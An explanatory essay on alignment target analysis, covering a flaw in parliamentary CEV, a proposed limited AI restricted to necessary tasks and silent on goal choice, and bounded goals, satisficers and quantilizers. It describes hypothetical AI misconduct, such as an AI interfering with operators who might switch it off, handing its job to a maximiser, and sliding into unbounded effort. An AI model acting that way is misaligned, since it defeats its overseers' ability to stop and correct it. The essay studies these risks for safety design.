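# Restricting an AI to narrow, well-defined tasks so that it does not interfere with the choice of an alignment target

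## Background: choosing a goal for an autonomous AI, and checking the choice

An alignment target is the goal or decision procedure that the designers of an autonomous AI try to give it. Alignment target analysis (ATA) is the study of what would happen if they succeeded. It concerns an AI that would come after the first powerful systems and pursue long-term goals without human direction. An earlier, more limited AI, such as one that stops rival AI projects, may already be running while people choose that later AI's goal, and it could distort their analysis or settle the outcome by accident. In October 2024 Thomas Cederborg, a researcher who works on alignment targets, sketched a safeguard in which the earlier AI does only what is strictly necessary for a few well-defined tasks and stays silent on the choice of goal. The case for this restriction starts with how hard that choice is and how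 few people have examined it.

### Hitting a target and judging it

People who work on alignment often split the problem in two. *How to specify an alignment target* (Juggins, 2025) describes one half as working out how to align an AI to anything at all, and the other as deciding which goals or values to pick. Either half can fail without the other. Suppose a team wants an AI that minimises suffering. If they fail to align it to that goal, they might get a system that removes frowning faces from photographs, which better engineering would fix. If they succeed, the AI has a reason to kill everyone painlessly, since the dead do not suffer, and better engineering only makes that disaster more likely.

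ATA deals with this latter kind of failure. In *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, Chi and Cederborg (2024) describe the basic method as taking a proposed target, assuming that somebody hits it, and working out what follows. Because it assumes success, ATA offers no protection against an AI that ends up with a goal nobody intended. Cederborg concedes that AI could still cause extinction even if people solved ATA completely tomorrow.

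People can show that a particular target is bad without finding a good one, or even knowing what would make a target good. Chi and Cederborg describe a cycle in which someone proposes a target, someone else finds a critical flaw, the proposer revises the target, and the search for flaws begins again. Each flaw found makes a project less likely to aim at that target.

Juggins himself finds the two-way split unsatisfying, partly because some targets are easier to implement than others, so a team can't settle one half while ignoring the other. That seems right, but it doesn't undermine ATA, because a proposal that would be terrible if it worked is bad whether it is easy or hard to build.

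### Which kinds of AI need a target

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished several types of advanced AI by what they are for. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad, long-range aims in the world without waiting for commands. Chi and Cederborg use the term Sovereign AI in this last sense. Their worry about alignment targets concerns Sovereign AI, because an oracle or a genie leaves people to decide what happens next.

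A limited AI here means one that does a bounded job and does not decide the future at large. The standard example is a genie with a very short list of permitted commands, which shuts down competing AI projects at its operators' request. An oracle can also be limited if people ask it only about the bounded job. An oracle that people consult about which goal to give a Sovereign AI is not limited, even if it never acts, because its answers affect that choice.

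Whether an AI is a genie or a sovereign depends on the command it is given. If the operators order an AI to shut down all *bad* AI projects reliably and on its own, somebody must already have decided what counts as bad. Chi and Cederborg think that many decisions about the eventual target would be built into such an AI.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known target for a Sovereign AI is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in 2004 in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. The classic wording, repeated on LessWrong's reference page of the same name, appeals to the wishes we would have "if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to being the people we hope to be. Yudkowsky's later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice from the refrigerator.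 There is none, so you bring lemonade, because your friend would have asked for that if they had known what you know about the refrigerator. CEV applies the same step to everyone alive and to a much larger gap in knowledge. The AI then acts where the extrapolated wishes agree and holds back where they don't. For example, it would protect people from a hostile AI, because nearly everyone would want that, but it would not intervene in disagreements about pizza toppings.

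Part of the appeal is political, since people who disagree about what is good might still agree on a procedure for finding out, much as two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree on how to measure it. A procedure also leaves room for moral progress. Yudkowsky remarks that the ancient Greeks would have asked for glorious deaths in battle if they had written their own values into a superintelligence.

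Yudkowsky never intended CEV for a project's first AI. On Arbital, he recommends it for the second, after a "Task AGI" (a general AI that carries out assigned tasks) has performed some relatively simple act that removes the immediate danger. The classic route to a Sovereign AI therefore already includes building a limited AI first.

Billions of extrapolated people will want different things, and they will also disagree about how to resolve their differences. Any working version of CEV needs a rule for combining their wishes, and Cederborg found a problem in one such rule.

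### A parliament with a dangerous fallback

Cederborg traces the history of the rule in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). In a 2009 blog post, Bostrom suggested that a person torn between several ethical theories should imagine a parliament in which delegates for each theory bargain over what to do. The Arbital entry, which Cederborg dates to 2016, applied the idea to CEV. Cederborg named the result Parliamentarian CEV, or PCEV. In PCEV, every person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate and then vote on what the AI will do. Cederborg assumes that each delegate represents its person perfectly, so that he can examine the bargaining separately from any doubts about extrapolation.

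The delegates must bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, although no lottery takes place. This rule is meant to protect minorities. A bloc with 10 percent of the votes is treated as having a 10 percent chance of getting its way, so the other 90 percent have a reason to offer it something. The rule also leads delegates to expect that, if the talks fail, everyone will vote for a personal favourite and a random delegate will in effect become dictator. A delegate will accept any deal they prefer to that outcome.

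Take a parliament of three. Delegates A and B want roughly the same good future, which each of them values at +1, and they value an empty future at 0. Delegate C wants A and B to suffer, as an end in itself and not as a bluff. Three outcomes are on the table:

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B | Value to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Lesser punishment of A and B | −30 | −30 | +0.5 |
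| Maximum punishment of A and B | −100 | −100 | +1 |

If the talks fail, the fallback is a two-in-three chance of the good future and a one-in-three chance of maximum punishment. This is worth (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −100), or about −32.7, to A and B, and 1/3 to C. C therefore refuses the good future, which is worth 0 to C, and A and B refuse maximum punishment. Lesser punishment is worth −30 to A and B and 0.5 to C, which makes it the only outcome in the table that all three prefer to the fallback. The parliament therefore agrees unanimously to punish A and B.

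C's power comes entirely from the wish to harm. If C were merely greedy, and as dictator would take everything, that outcome would be worth 0 to A and B. Their fallback would then be +0.67, and they would reject any deal worth less. If C wanted to hurt them moderately, at −10 each, their fallback would be about −2.7. C has one vote in all three cases, but the crueller C's wishes are, the worse the deal A and B will accept.

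A small share of such delegates is enough. Let *p* be the share of delegates who want to hurt the rest, and *h* the harm they would do, measured against a good future worth 1. The fallback is worth (1 − *p*) − *ph* to everyone else, which drops below zero once *h* exceeds (1 − *p*)/*p*. In a note added to the Arbital entry in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Cederborg with the point and writes that such delegates, whom he calls "trolls", "can steal the entire future". In his example, 1 percent of delegates are trolls and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. The formula gives 0.99 − 1.00, or −0.01, so the other 99 percent would do slightly better by handing over every resource in the universe in exchange for being left unharmed.

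In Cederborg's own, grimmer version, the fanatics believe that heretics deserve eternal torment and will settle for a lesser punishment only if most of the heretics' delegates vote for it. That lesser punishment can still be monstrous if a sufficiently clever AI could devise something far worse to threaten them with.

A limit on human preferences would keep *h* from growing without bound, which would weaken the argument but not defeat it. With *h* capped at 10 and 1 percent of trolls, the fallback for everyone else is 0.89, compared with 0.99 if the dictators were harmless. The trolls can no longer take everything, but they still gain from being cruel. A reader who later reviewed Cederborg's post made a similar point using an example with five people, a supply of cake and spankings, and one sadist.

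Two points may soften this criticism of CEV. Yudkowsky accepted it as more than sufficient reason not to use a random dictator as the fallback, and added that CEV probably wasn't a good thing for unenhanced humans to attempt anyway. The Arbital entry also contains no worked-out parliament. Yudkowsky mentions Bostrom's model there to reassure animal-rights activists that a small group with strong feelings could protect animals under CEV without seizing control of it, but the same feature rewards strong feelings of every kind.

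To fix this, Cederborg proposes that the AI take account of a preference about a person, say Steve, only if the preference amounts to concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI counting it. This rule removes the threat of maximum punishment and, with it, the fanatics' leverage. He presents the rule as necessary but not sufficient for an acceptable target, and its effect would depend heavily on how the designers define "concern for well-being".

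A commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* asked why not simply exclude the fanatics, then answered that the more people or moral views the designers rule out in advance, the harder it becomes for everyone to agree on the target. The prospect of such agreement was one of the main arguments for CEV.

Some researchers still favour parliamentary approaches to alignment. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, for example, ends by arguing for one. Whether such a proposal shares PCEV's flaw depends on what its delegates expect to happen if they fail to agree.

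### The tyranny of a lukewarm majority

Cederborg warned in 2023 that the obvious remedy, counting votes instead of imagining a lottery, would let any solid majority, however narrow, do whatever it liked to everybody else. Chi and Cederborg later illustrated the warning with an example that uses the Condorcet criterion, a standard of fairness from voting theory under which an option should win if it would beat every other option in a head-to-head majority vote.

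Suppose 51 percent of people agree about everything and would mildly prefer the other 49 percent to suffer as much as possible. The majority's first choice beats each alternative by 51 to 49, so an AI that obeys the criterion must carry it out. The criterion ignores how strongly people on either side feel. In a population of 100, every vote would have the same result even if the 51 gained 0.01 units each and the 49 lost 100 units each, for a total gain of 0.51 and a total loss of 4,900.

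Political theorists have long known about oppressive majorities, but Chi and Cederborg argue that a familiar rule can behave differently when an AI applies it. In ordinary politics, a majority of 51 percent rarely agrees on everything, and nobody can turn on 49 percent of a country without risking losses, whereas a Sovereign AI could. The parliament went wrong in a similar way. Bostrom designed it for the ethical theories one person considers, and few people give credence to a theory that demands that the other theories be hurt, but among billions of people, some do want to hurt others.

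Chi and Cederborg conclude from the PCEV episode that flaws in alignment targets are hard to notice, but the evidence is somewhat ambiguous. Cederborg's blog post came fourteen years after Bostrom's and seven years after the Arbital entry. The flaw may have lasted that long because it was subtle or because hardly anyone was looking, and demonstrating it takes only a few lines of arithmetic once someone thinks to ask about the fallback. Under either explanation, a flaw in the next proposal could also go unnoticed.

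### Who does this work, and who doubts that it is urgent

Chi and Cederborg wrote in September 2024 that, as far as they could tell, nobody was working on ATA full time. Cederborg has done most of the existing work. Between August 2023 and January 2025 he published eight posts, under the name ThomasCederborg, on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a large AI safety readership. Readers' scores for the posts range from 1 to 27 points. He asks for collaborators and funding on his profile. Chi, who helped write the 2024 post, says in it that she hasn't thought deeply about many of its claims and disagrees with some details.

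Some readers disputed the count of zero. A member of Orthogonal, a group that tries to state alignment targets as mathematical problems, pointed to its attempts to express the CEV of a single person or small group in that form. Cederborg answered that designing targets may teach people to spot flaws but does not replace a project whose purpose is to find them. Another commenter, Nathan Helm-Burger, suspected that some people work on targets quietly because admitting to wanting to build a Sovereign AI is politically unpopular and might provoke rivals. If so, their secrecy makes flaws harder to find, because others cannot read the proposals.

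The more serious disagreement is about priorities. Helm-Burger agrees that current proposals for value targets look disastrous, and he encouraged Cederborg to continue, but he was not persuaded that other alignment researchers should switch to Cederborg's line of work. He favours aiming for corrigible AI, which accepts correction from the people in charge, and he thinks plans for the next two or three years should prioritise whatever seems most likely to bring about a stable delay in AI progress. He also doubts that the likely decision-makers, such as the US government and its armed forces, would ever irreversibly hand power to an AI, even one they believed shared their values.

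In his reply, Cederborg describes the case he fears, in which someone can launch a Sovereign AI, nobody can find anything wrong with the proposed target, and time is short. He gives no probability for this, and one would be hard to estimate. Helm-Burger's doubt is a reasonable guess about how governments behave today, but it is a weaker reason to leave targets unexamined, because it has to hold for every government or group that might one day control such a system.

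Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, objected that nobody should build a Sovereign AI at all. He would keep powerful systems out of the economy and inside secure laboratories modelled on the physics centre CERN. This is a weaker objection to ATA than it looks, because someone who opposes every Sovereign AI project can still use ATA's arguments to try to talk a particular team out of its project.

Other doubts are based on what AI companies do. One reader of the 2024 post expected future targets to develop from documents like OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Juggins's *How to specify an alignment target* takes this approach, treating the Model Spec and Anthropic's written constitution for its Claude models as parts of alignment targets already in use. It follows such targets from a high-level idea, through a detailed specification, to the data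 on which a company trains the model.

He also sorts targets by who can change them later. People set a static target once and for all. For a semi-static target, they set a procedure once, and the AI follows it from then on. CEV is his example. With a fully dynamic target, people stay in control and can change the AI's values at any time, as with an AI that reliably follows instructions. A dynamic target can turn static by accident if a company's method for updating its models stops working on a system that has become too capable. The last target the company installed would then stay in place.

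Seth Herd, who writes about instruction-following AI, commented under Juggins's essay that interest in alignment targets had fallen as researchers focused on understanding and steering current systems. He still thinks people must do the work on targets before anyone launches a fully autonomous AI. The essay *Time to think about ASI constitutions* discusses the limitations of earlier attempts, including CEV, to decide how to direct an artificial superintelligence.

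*Conflating value alignment and intent alignment* helps explain the drift. Value alignment means building a Sovereign AI whose values are close enough to ours. Personal intent alignment means building an AI that follows instructions or does what a given person wants now, and most work on present-day methods aims at something close to this. If the first powerful systems will follow instructions, it is natural to study those first and leave the goals of a Sovereign AI for later, when people may have more time, better AI assistants or enhanced minds.

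Chi and Cederborg accept that any of these might help, but deny that anyone can rely on them. A future technique might make people very good at hitting targets but no better than we are at judging them, because the skills differ and the first successful project may never have selected people for judgment. An AI that halts every rival project may provide less time than its builders hope, since the people who control it can still pressure one another. The AI might also influence the choice of target, and anyone who plans to choose later is relying on the earlier system to leave the choice open.

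## The proposal: only necessary, well-defined tasks, and silence on the choice of goal

Cederborg states the restriction in two sentences of a comment he posted in October 2024 under his own essay, *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* (2024). The comment came from a dispute about the essay's title, which explains much about the AI he describes.

### Dave's AI

Cederborg's original title included the phrase "a Pivotal Act AI". In alignment writing, a pivotal act is a step that greatly improves humanity's prospects, and the usual example is stopping every rival AI project. One reader objected that an act is not pivotal unless it gives people ample time. Another, Martin Randall, showed from the published definition that it can be. Cederborg agreed with Randall about the definition but changed the title anyway, because it implied that launching the AI was good,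 and he had meant to leave that open. He then made up a scenario that would fit the old title, in which the launch is clearly good but people still run short of time.

In this scenario, a designer named Dave launches Dave's AI (DAI) when another AI would otherwise almost certainly have killed everyone. DAI permanently shuts down all competing AI projects. It also reliably prevents designers from missing the alignment target they aim at, so people get whichever target they choose. DAI leaves that choice to others. Cederborg says his point holds whoever chooses, but as an example he has the UN Security Council authorise DAI and a global electorate choose the target.

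Dave places two limits on DAI, for different reasons:

- DAI does only what is absolutely necessary to complete a carefully chosen set of well-defined tasks. Dave hopes to reduce definitional risk, which is the risk that an AI acts on a precise meaning of a term that differs from what its designers meant or would accept.
- DAI does not discuss ATA. Dave hopes to avoid accidental interference with people's choice of target.

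Cederborg assumes both limits and doesn't argue that anyone could build an AI that has them. He says he is making very optimistic assumptions, including that only one of the many targets under discussion, which he calls VarAI, still has a hidden flaw. The AI's silence matters because a reader could otherwise ask why an AI that can stop every rival project doesn't tell the voters about the flaw. Since it stays silent, people have to find the flaw themselves in the little time they have, and Cederborg concludes that doing ATA now would reduce the risk.

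The comment shows what one critic of alignment targets thinks a careful designer would want, but it is not evidence that the limits would work. ThomasCederborg's LessWrong posts don't develop the design further, and the only later one, from January 2025, is about a problem that many alignment targets share.

### Why Dave needs both limits

A separate rule of silence tells DAI where to stop when a task overlaps with ATA. The rule about necessity already forbids DAI from discussing ATA if it can finish its tasks without doing so. That seems to be enough when the task is shutting down rivals, but it is less clear that it is enough when the task is making sure that designers hit their target. To tell whether a design will hit a target, DAI has to work out what the target would mean in practice, which is close to what an analyst does when checking it for flaws. Suppose the designers ask whether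 their design implements the target, and the full answer is "yes, and nearly all of you will hate the result". Only the "yes" is part of DAI's task. The rest is ATA, so under the rule of silence DAI leaves it out.

Silence is not enough either, because an AI that never mentioned alignment targets could still settle the choice by shutting down the projects that favoured one of them, or by changing who may vote. Restricting the AI to necessary tasks guards against this.

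Cederborg describes a scenario similar to DAI in a comment under *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*. A global electorate controls a tool AI, and anyone who wants to launch a Sovereign AI needs a two-thirds majority in a referendum. To prevent inadvertent manipulation, the designers allow the tool AI to discuss only topics absolutely necessary for shutting down unauthorised projects. Someone then finds a way to make it explain how to implement Sovereign AI proposals, but nobody gets it to discuss ATA. The voters therefore have expert help with building a Sovereign AI but not with judging one. DAI has the same imbalance by design, because it guarantees that people will hit their target but gives no guidance on whether they should want to hit it.

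### How doing less could reduce definitional risk

The limited AI in the main essay is far more ambitious than DAI. It uploads a group of augmented humans (people with artificially enhanced minds), gives them unlimited time to think, and keeps them calm, rational and sane indefinitely. "Calm", "rational" and "sane" are hard to define, and an AI with a slightly wrong definition of "rational" could gradually change what those people want. Cederborg deals with this by stipulating that someone has fully solved all the definitional issues. Dave instead restricts what DAI does, so it never tries to keep anybody rational and doesn't need a definition of rationality.

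A made-up example shows why this might help. Suppose a task depends on three terms, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong in a way that matters. The chance that all three are right is 0.95³, or about 86 percent. With twenty terms, it is about 36 percent.

The gain is smaller if the remaining terms are hard to define. DAI still needs definitions of "competing AI project" and "missing the target". Even deferring to a global electorate requires definitions, because DAI can't recognise a valid decision without some rule about who may vote and how large a majority they need. Dave can limit the risk of a bad definition to a short list of terms he has thought about carefully, but he can't remove it by leaving things out.

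### Accidental interference

Accidental interference is any unintended influence of the AI on how people analyse or choose an alignment target. The AI doesn't have to be hostile, or to be trying to persuade anyone. Cederborg uses the phrase without defining it, but his writings, including the post with Chi, suggest four routes:

- Definitions built into the AI can settle parts of the choice before anyone discusses them.
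- The AI can voice opinions that sway the people who consult it.
- The AI can change who takes part in the decision, or how long they have to make it.
- People can draw conclusions from what the AI does, or from what it declines to do.

In *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, Chi and Cederborg describe two ways an AI assistant could influence the choice of an alignment target: through its built-in definitions and through the opinions it voices. An assistant that helps us achieve "what we want to achieve" must have some way of handling disagreements, including disagreements about how to settle disagreements. By building this in, its designers make part of the choice. This risk grows the more an AI can help with ATA. Developers also train current systems to comply with certain moral ideas as well as to do what users ask. If an assistant's views affect what people choose, its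 designers may have picked an alignment target without knowing which one. Chi and Cederborg say this seems plausible but give no measurements of it.

*Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* illustrates how an AI can affect who decides and when. In its scenario, a limited AI lets a group of augmented humans launch a Sovereign AI by majority vote. It also lets a majority take away anyone's vote, in case an augmentation goes wrong. The newest generation then discovers that its values have drifted. The safety rule shortens the deliberation because the others could find out and take away this generation's vote at any time, which gives it a strong reason to push for an early launch.

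A voting threshold can do the same. Suppose 70 percent of voters favour a target, and their share falls by one percentage point a year. If the AI requires a simple majority, supporters have twenty years before they can no longer launch. If it requires two thirds, they have a little over three. The stricter rule, which looks safer, puts this majority under more pressure to act quickly.

The influence that is hardest to prevent comes from what people infer from the AI's behaviour. In another comment under *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, Cederborg imagines a man called Bob who asks an AI a factual question. A straight answer would overturn Bob's whole morality. A slightly obscured answer would change it less, but in a different direction, and an honest refusal would send him into a tailspin. The AI can foresee how a straight answer would change Bob's morality, but all three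 options would change him in some way.

DAI's silence could also mislead people in less extreme cases than Bob's. If DAI helps a team perfect its design without commenting on the target, voters may take this as approval, even though DAI would give the same help and stay just as quiet if the target were terrible. To avoid this mistake, voters would need to know that DAI stays silent about every target and believe that it makes no exceptions.

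Dave's rules therefore cover some routes better than others. The rule of silence deals fairly directly with voiced opinions, and the rule about necessity should reduce the number of built-in definitions and changes to the decision process, but neither rule controls what people infer.

### An older relative: Bostrom's "domesticity"

Bostrom proposed something similar in *Superintelligence*, where "domesticity" is one of four ways of choosing an AI's motives. John Danaher summarises the idea in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014). Specifying how a superintelligence should behave in the world at large seems extremely difficult, because the designers would have to get every trade-off right in every situation, but it might be feasible to do so for one situation. The designers would therefore try to make the AI want to act only on a small scale, in a narrow context and in a few permitted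 ways. Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group, *Superintelligence 14*, add that if the AI deals with only a small part of the world, its designers have a simpler world to think about when they write down its goals.

This is a good argument for Dave's rule about necessary tasks, but it doesn't fully apply to it. DAI does only a few kinds of things, but it does them everywhere because a rival project could start in any country, so Dave doesn't get the simpler world that makes domesticity attractive.

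Domesticity also includes nothing like the rule of silence. Its classic example is an oracle, which could stay in its box and still steer an electorate that asked it about alignment targets.

Danaher also describes two weaknesses of domesticity that apply to DAI. The AI's understanding of a small impact has to match ours, and even an oracle might acquire vast resources to make sure its answers are correct. A member of Grace's reading group was surprised that Bostrom considered domesticity easier than specifying values directly. Bostrom had argued earlier in the book that even the goal of making exactly ten paperclips could lead an AI to cover the universe with computing infrastructure.

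### What has to be true for the strategy to work

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* explains why giving an AI bounded tasks might be safer than building a Sovereign AI, though it describes the improvement as a step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The AI can ask its users questions before and during a task, and it needs only as much power as the task requires. Telling an AI how to cure cancer without killing the patients is hard, but it might be simpler than telling it everything that people value.

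In the discussion below the article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts that this adds much safety. He doesn't think an AI can carry out instructions well unless it can also predict what its users would consider harmful. If it can predict that, he sees little reason to make it wait for a human at every longer-term decision, since waiting would put it at a great disadvantage. Yudkowsky replies that an AI could try to avoid all unnecessary effects, and report the large ones for people to check, without knowing which effects people would consider harmful. He thinks there is a more than 50 percent chance that a Sovereign AI is much harder to build than such a system.

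Dave's strategy depends on Yudkowsky being right about this, and it also gives up part of his safeguard. If DAI helps a team hit its target, the largest effect it could report would be what the resulting Sovereign AI will do to the world, but DAI may not discuss that.

The proposal depends on five claims all being true. DAI's tasks must end, although stopping rivals "permanently" sounds more like an ongoing duty than a task that can be finished. Dave must be able to define the terms of those tasks. DAI must do only what the tasks require, and it must not interfere with people's deliberation about targets. Finally, the system must stay narrow even when the people in charge want it to do more. Arbital describes this last problem as moral hazard and argues that the users of a task AI face temptation for as long as they use the system, whereas the builders of a Sovereign AI face it mainly during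 development.

These claims also depend on one another. If a task has no clear end, for example, an AI can always find another precaution that makes success slightly more certain, so a rule that permits whatever is necessary rules out little.

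## Giving a task an end: bounded goals and bounded effort

An AI ordered to do something small can still have no reason ever to stop. Yudkowsky's definition of a task, in Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, is meant to exclude such orders. A task is a goal that an AI can achieve as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task, because it covers paperclips anywhere and at any time, and more effort always gives a better result. The definition applies to the AI's own subgoals as well as to the goal its users give it.

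Designers can limit space and time by naming a place and a deadline. Limiting effort is harder.

### A cauldron that is never certainly full

In Disney's version of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and the broomstick keeps adding water until the workshop floods. Arbital adds a deadline of 1 pm and treats the broomstick as an expected-utility maximiser. Such an AI gives every possible outcome a score, called its utility, and picks the plan with the highest probability-weighted average score. The broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full by 1 pm, and 0 otherwise.

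This looks like a task because it concerns one cauldron and one morning, and no outcome scores higher than a full cauldron. But the AI can't be certain that the cauldron is full, since its camera might be faulty or its memory corrupt. Under Cromwell's rule, a principle of probability theory, no factual claim should be given a probability of exactly 1. An AI that follows the rule can always raise its expected score a little by pouring in another bucket.

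Suppose the cauldron looks full and the AI puts its chance of success at 0.99. Suppose also that each further bucket halves the remaining doubt:

| Extra buckets | Chance of success | Gain from the latest bucket | Gain if each bucket costs 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.005 | +0.004 |
| 2 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | +0.0015 |
| 3 | 0.99875 | 0.00125 | +0.00025 |
| 4 | 0.999375 | 0.000625 | −0.000375 |

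The gain from each extra bucket shrinks but never reaches zero, so without a penalty per bucket the maximiser keeps pouring, even after twenty extra buckets have reduced its doubt to about one in a hundred million. With a penalty of 0.001 per bucket, it stops after three extra buckets, because the gain from a fourth would be smaller than the penalty.

Arbital's own remedy is to change how the AI chooses. An expected-utility satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility is good enough, for instance at least 0.95. With success at 0.99, it stops at once. (The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea of satisficing in the 1950s to describe how people settle for an adequate option instead of searching for the best.)

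The threshold has to apply to the AI's choice of plan, because capping the utility doesn't have the same effect. The cauldron's utility is already capped at 1, but the AI maximises the *probability* of reaching 1, which can always go up.

An AI penalised for effort is still a maximiser, so it will look for anything the designers forgot to penalise. If they penalise the use of buckets but not hoses, it has a reason to use a hose. Getting the size of the penalty somewhat wrong does little harm in this example. If the designers made the penalty per bucket a thousand times smaller, the AI would pour thirteen extra buckets instead of three.

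Another simple fix, making excess count as failure, isn't enough. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make *exactly* ten paperclips. It has no reason to make an eleventh, but it can still doubt whether it has made ten, or whether all ten meet the definition of a paperclip, so it endlessly counts them and builds better instruments to check them.

### What a threshold leaves open

The 0.95 rule lets the AI stop but doesn't forbid it to do more. Flooding the whole workshop would also fill the cauldron with high probability, so a satisficer may choose that plan. As Arbital points out, the AI may also destroy the world after 1 pm, since the goal covers only what happens before then. Excluding such plans requires a further restriction, such as a penalty for side effects.

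The AI's internal processes need limits too. An AI with a well-bounded goal might still contain a subprocess that tries to improve memory efficiency as far as possible, a task with no natural end. Current agents built on language models have a milder form of this problem. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "goal drift", in which a temporary subgoal, such as retrieving evidence or verifying an answer, comes to dominate the overall task. Each action may be reasonable in isolation, but the agent spends its resources on steps that contribute little to completing the task.

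A threshold can even require drastic action. Suppose DAI must have a 95 percent chance of completing its task, and there is a 10 percent chance that its operators will switch it off first. No plan that leaves the switch alone can exceed 90 percent, so any acceptable plan has to interfere with the operators. A lower threshold would avoid this, as would counting being switched off as an acceptable end to the task. Either way, Dave has to anticipate the problem before he chooses the threshold.

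The word "permanently" causes more trouble. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a rival project gets past DAI, the total chance of failure exceeds 5 percent after about 51 years. To keep the total below 5 percent forever, DAI would have to keep reducing the yearly risk indefinitely. A 0.95 threshold therefore doesn't turn permanent prevention into a task with an end.

Dave could instead order DAI to stop rivals for one year and then wait for a new order. Each order would end, but it would need a stricter success threshold. For a 95 percent chance of success over twenty years, each yearly order would need about a 99.74 percent chance, if failures are independent. The more Dave fears a single failure, the higher he has to set the threshold, and the closer DAI comes to behaving like the maximiser he wanted to avoid.

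For this, designers want *mild optimisation*. Arbital illustrates it with an AI that, when asked to paint one car pink, paints one car and stops because it isn't trying very hard to maximise its score. Mild optimisation differs from having few side effects, since an AI could try relentlessly to minimise side effects. It also requires more than a threshold, because nothing prevents a satisficer from trying much harder than necessary.

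A satisficer might, for example, build a maximiser to do its task. *MIRI's New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, acknowledges this objection and describes a design by the institute's researcher Jessica Taylor that might avoid it.

### Quantilizers: choosing at random from good, ordinary actions

Taylor's design, the quantilizer, starts from a distribution of actions that the designers trust. This might be a list of things a person could do in the situation, weighted by how likely a person is to do each of them. The AI then chooses as follows:

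1. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
2. It keeps the best ones, up to a chosen fraction *q* of the distribution's total probability.
3. It picks one of those at random, with the same relative weights as before.

With *q* = 1, the AI imitates the trusted distribution. As *q* approaches zero, it approaches a maximiser that can choose only among actions the distribution contains. At values in between, it does better than typical human behaviour while making extreme actions unlikely. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, whereas a search for the "best" apple could select the rotten one if the measure of quality is faulty.

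The attraction is a guarantee about costs that the designers never managed to write down. Let *P*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the trusted distribution, and let *C*(*a*) be its true cost, which is never negative. Keeping only the best fraction *q* makes each remaining action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. The expected cost therefore satisfies

E[cost of quantilizer] ≤ Σ (*P*(*a*)/*q*) × *C*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × E[cost of trusted distribution],

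where the sum runs over all actions. Extending it to the actions the AI has discarded can only make it larger, because no cost is negative. With *q* = 0.01, the expected cost is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution.

For example, suppose a distribution contains 10,000 equally likely actions, of which 9,999 are harmless and one does 1,000,000 units of damage. Choosing at random does 100 units of damage in expectation. Suppose also that the harmful action has the highest expected utility, because the designers' utility function omits the damage. A maximiser always picks it and does 1,000,000 units of damage. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks it one time in a hundred, so its expected damage is 10,000. This is exactly 100 times the expected damage of choosing at random, so the bound can't be any tighter in general.

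MIRI reports that Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with this kind of cost guarantee. If a strategy made any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as in the trusted distribution, all the cost might come from that action, and the guarantee would fail. Each action therefore has a maximum permitted probability, and a quantilizer gets the most utility within these limits by giving the best actions their maximum first.

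A quantilizer also partly addresses the risk that an AI will hand its job over to a maximiser. If the trusted distribution rarely includes that step, a quantilizer will rarely take it. How rare the step is depends on whose behaviour the designers copy. Machine-learning engineers regularly build systems that optimise something, so it might be fairly common in a distribution based on their work.

### Why the guarantee is weak for an extraordinary task

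The factor of 1/*q* matters most when ordinary behaviour almost never completes the task. Suppose only one in a million actions in the trusted distribution would succeed. With *q* = 0.01, a quantilizer chooses from a pool 10,000 times larger than the set of successful actions, so it succeeds at most one time in 10,000. To succeed reliably, it needs a *q* of about one in a million, which raises the bound on expected harm to a million times that of the trusted distribution. The bound would then allow a catastrophe every time, even if ordinary behaviour had only a one-in-a-million chance of causing one.

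Shutting down every competing AI project in the world is this sort of task. Nobody has done it, and a distribution of ordinary human actions would contain very few ways of doing it. A designer could instead build the distribution from the plans of experts trying to achieve it, which would make success more common. But the designer would then have to trust those plans, including any bad features that many of them shared. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions are supposed to come from, which seems to me harder to answer for more unusual tasks.

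Long jobs weaken the guarantee further. If the AI quantilizes each step separately with *q* = 0.01, a particular sequence of three steps can become a million (100³) times as likely as before. Choosing a whole plan at once avoids this multiplication but requires a trusted distribution of whole plans. MIRI says ordinary quantilizers also do badly in repeated games and in situations where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

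LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A writer who favours making AIs risk-averse, replying to a reader in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, also calls training a quantilizer an open problem. The writer would instead give an AI diminishing marginal utility, so that each further gain matters less to it. That could make large gambles unattractive, but it wouldn't stop the broomstick, which gains nothing from extra water and keeps pouring only to become more certain that its task is done.

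### Limits on optimisation in trained models

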